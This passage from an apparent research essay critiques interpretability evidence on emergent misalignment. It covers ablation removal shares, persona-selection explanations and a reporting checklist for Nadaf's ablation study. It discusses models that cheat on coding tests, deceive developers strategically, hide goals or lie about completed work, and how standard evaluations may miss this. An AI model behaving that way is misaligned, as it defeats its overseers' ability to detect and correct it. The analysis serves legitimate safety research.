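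In the same study, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers to the eight standard questions at an average rate of 0.00, but discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. The standard questions also failed to detect the change in OpenAI's model that learned to cheat on coding tests.

The ablation experiments are even further from measuring strategic deception. A model that deceives strategically would try to mislead its developers about its goals or actions, perhaps over a long task, and would have reason to give a harmless answer to an open question about its one wish. None of the experiments behind the removal shares discussed so far tested for strategic deception.

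#### How far persona explanations reach

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the most developed case for extending persona explanations to other behavior. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on insecure code provides evidence about the Assistant's character. Since people who slip security holes into code are more likely to be malicious, the Assistant becomes more malicious in general.

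The account explains emergent misalignment well, including why the effect weakens when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. But emergent misalignment is part of the evidence for the account, so the account can't independently support extending results about emergent misalignment to other failures.

Marks and colleagues are open about this uncertainty. They describe a range of views about how much of a model's behavior its characters explain:

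- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters.
- On the "router" view, training has also produced a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and merely acts the part of the Assistant.

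Some researchers see two main reasons to expect characters to explain most of a model's behavior. Training after pretraining may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character is a simple way to fit that training. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more training after pretraining. Training can also produce goal-directed behavior without any characters, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from scratch.

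In one of their examples, a model could deceive without simulating a deceptive character. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, a direction for dishonesty would be inactive during the denial, and deleting that direction would not stop the denials. This would be fairly easy to test in a small model trained on made-up facts, by deleting such a direction and checking whether the denials stop.

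The observations that Marks and colleagues discuss don't settle which view is right. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model completed it with the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1%. Its pretrained version typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

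When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model named making paperclips as that goal, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think the model took this goal from fiction, since nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded it. This matters for removal shares because some of the misbehavior that is easiest to elicit may be easy to elicit because it belongs to a familiar character.

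They also warn of a streetlight effect. Representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that form later, in which case researchers will find a disproportionate number of them. Work on persona directions is especially prone to this bias because researchers build the directions from prompts about characters or pick latents whose descriptions mention manipulation and sarcasm. They would rarely consider a mechanism with no recognizable character.

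The fifth premise therefore needs its own experiments. Researchers could choose several behaviors that matter in practice, such as cheating on tests, lying about completed work and disabling safety checks, and report a separate removal share for each. If the same few directions accounted for most of each behavior, the claim about misalignment in general would be much more plausible.

### A reporting checklist

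Gupta and colleagues provide a general checklist for research on humanlike failures. The narrower one below covers what a reader needs to judge a removal share. The right-hand column applies it to Nadaf's ablation of a finished model, a good test case because Nadaf reports so much.

| What to report | Nadaf's ablation of a finished model |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and a threshold fixed in advance | Several thresholds for other tests; the 36% is compared only with a random control |
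| Where the directions came from | The parent model, before any harmful fine-tuning |
| Removal share, with an interval based on prompts | 36.0% (16.6% to 51.9%), over 83 groups of prompts |
| Rate of a control fine-tune, subtracted | Not subtracted |
| Effect of adding the directions, at the size of the shift that fine-tuning causes | Up to 45.4% misaligned, at doses not matched to that shift |
| Control that removes as much of the activation | Only a random subspace of equal dimension |
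| Coherence and general ability after ablation | No cost to general ability reported |
| Rate that remains, and what those answers are like | 17.7%, or 177,000 per million; no breakdown by type |
| Test for another mechanism in the remainder | None; other routes and a weak intervention both remain possible |
| Seeds, datasets and parent models | One misaligned model from one parent |
| Behaviors tested | One broad alignment score on open questions |

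The result supports the claim that the subspace is a cause of this model's misalignment, because the interval excludes zero and deleting a random subspace did not lower the rate. The result does not support calling the subspace the main cause, since almost the whole interval lies below half. One of the paper's headings describes the subspace as "necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment", but the text below it applies "necessary" only to the formation of misalignment during training and reports the 36% separately.

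Nadaf could fill several gaps in the right-hand column without training another model, by running a general knowledge test on the ablated model, deleting a meaningful subspace that holds a similar share of the activations, and sorting the remaining misaligned answers by type. Filling the row on seeds, datasets and parent models would take far more work.
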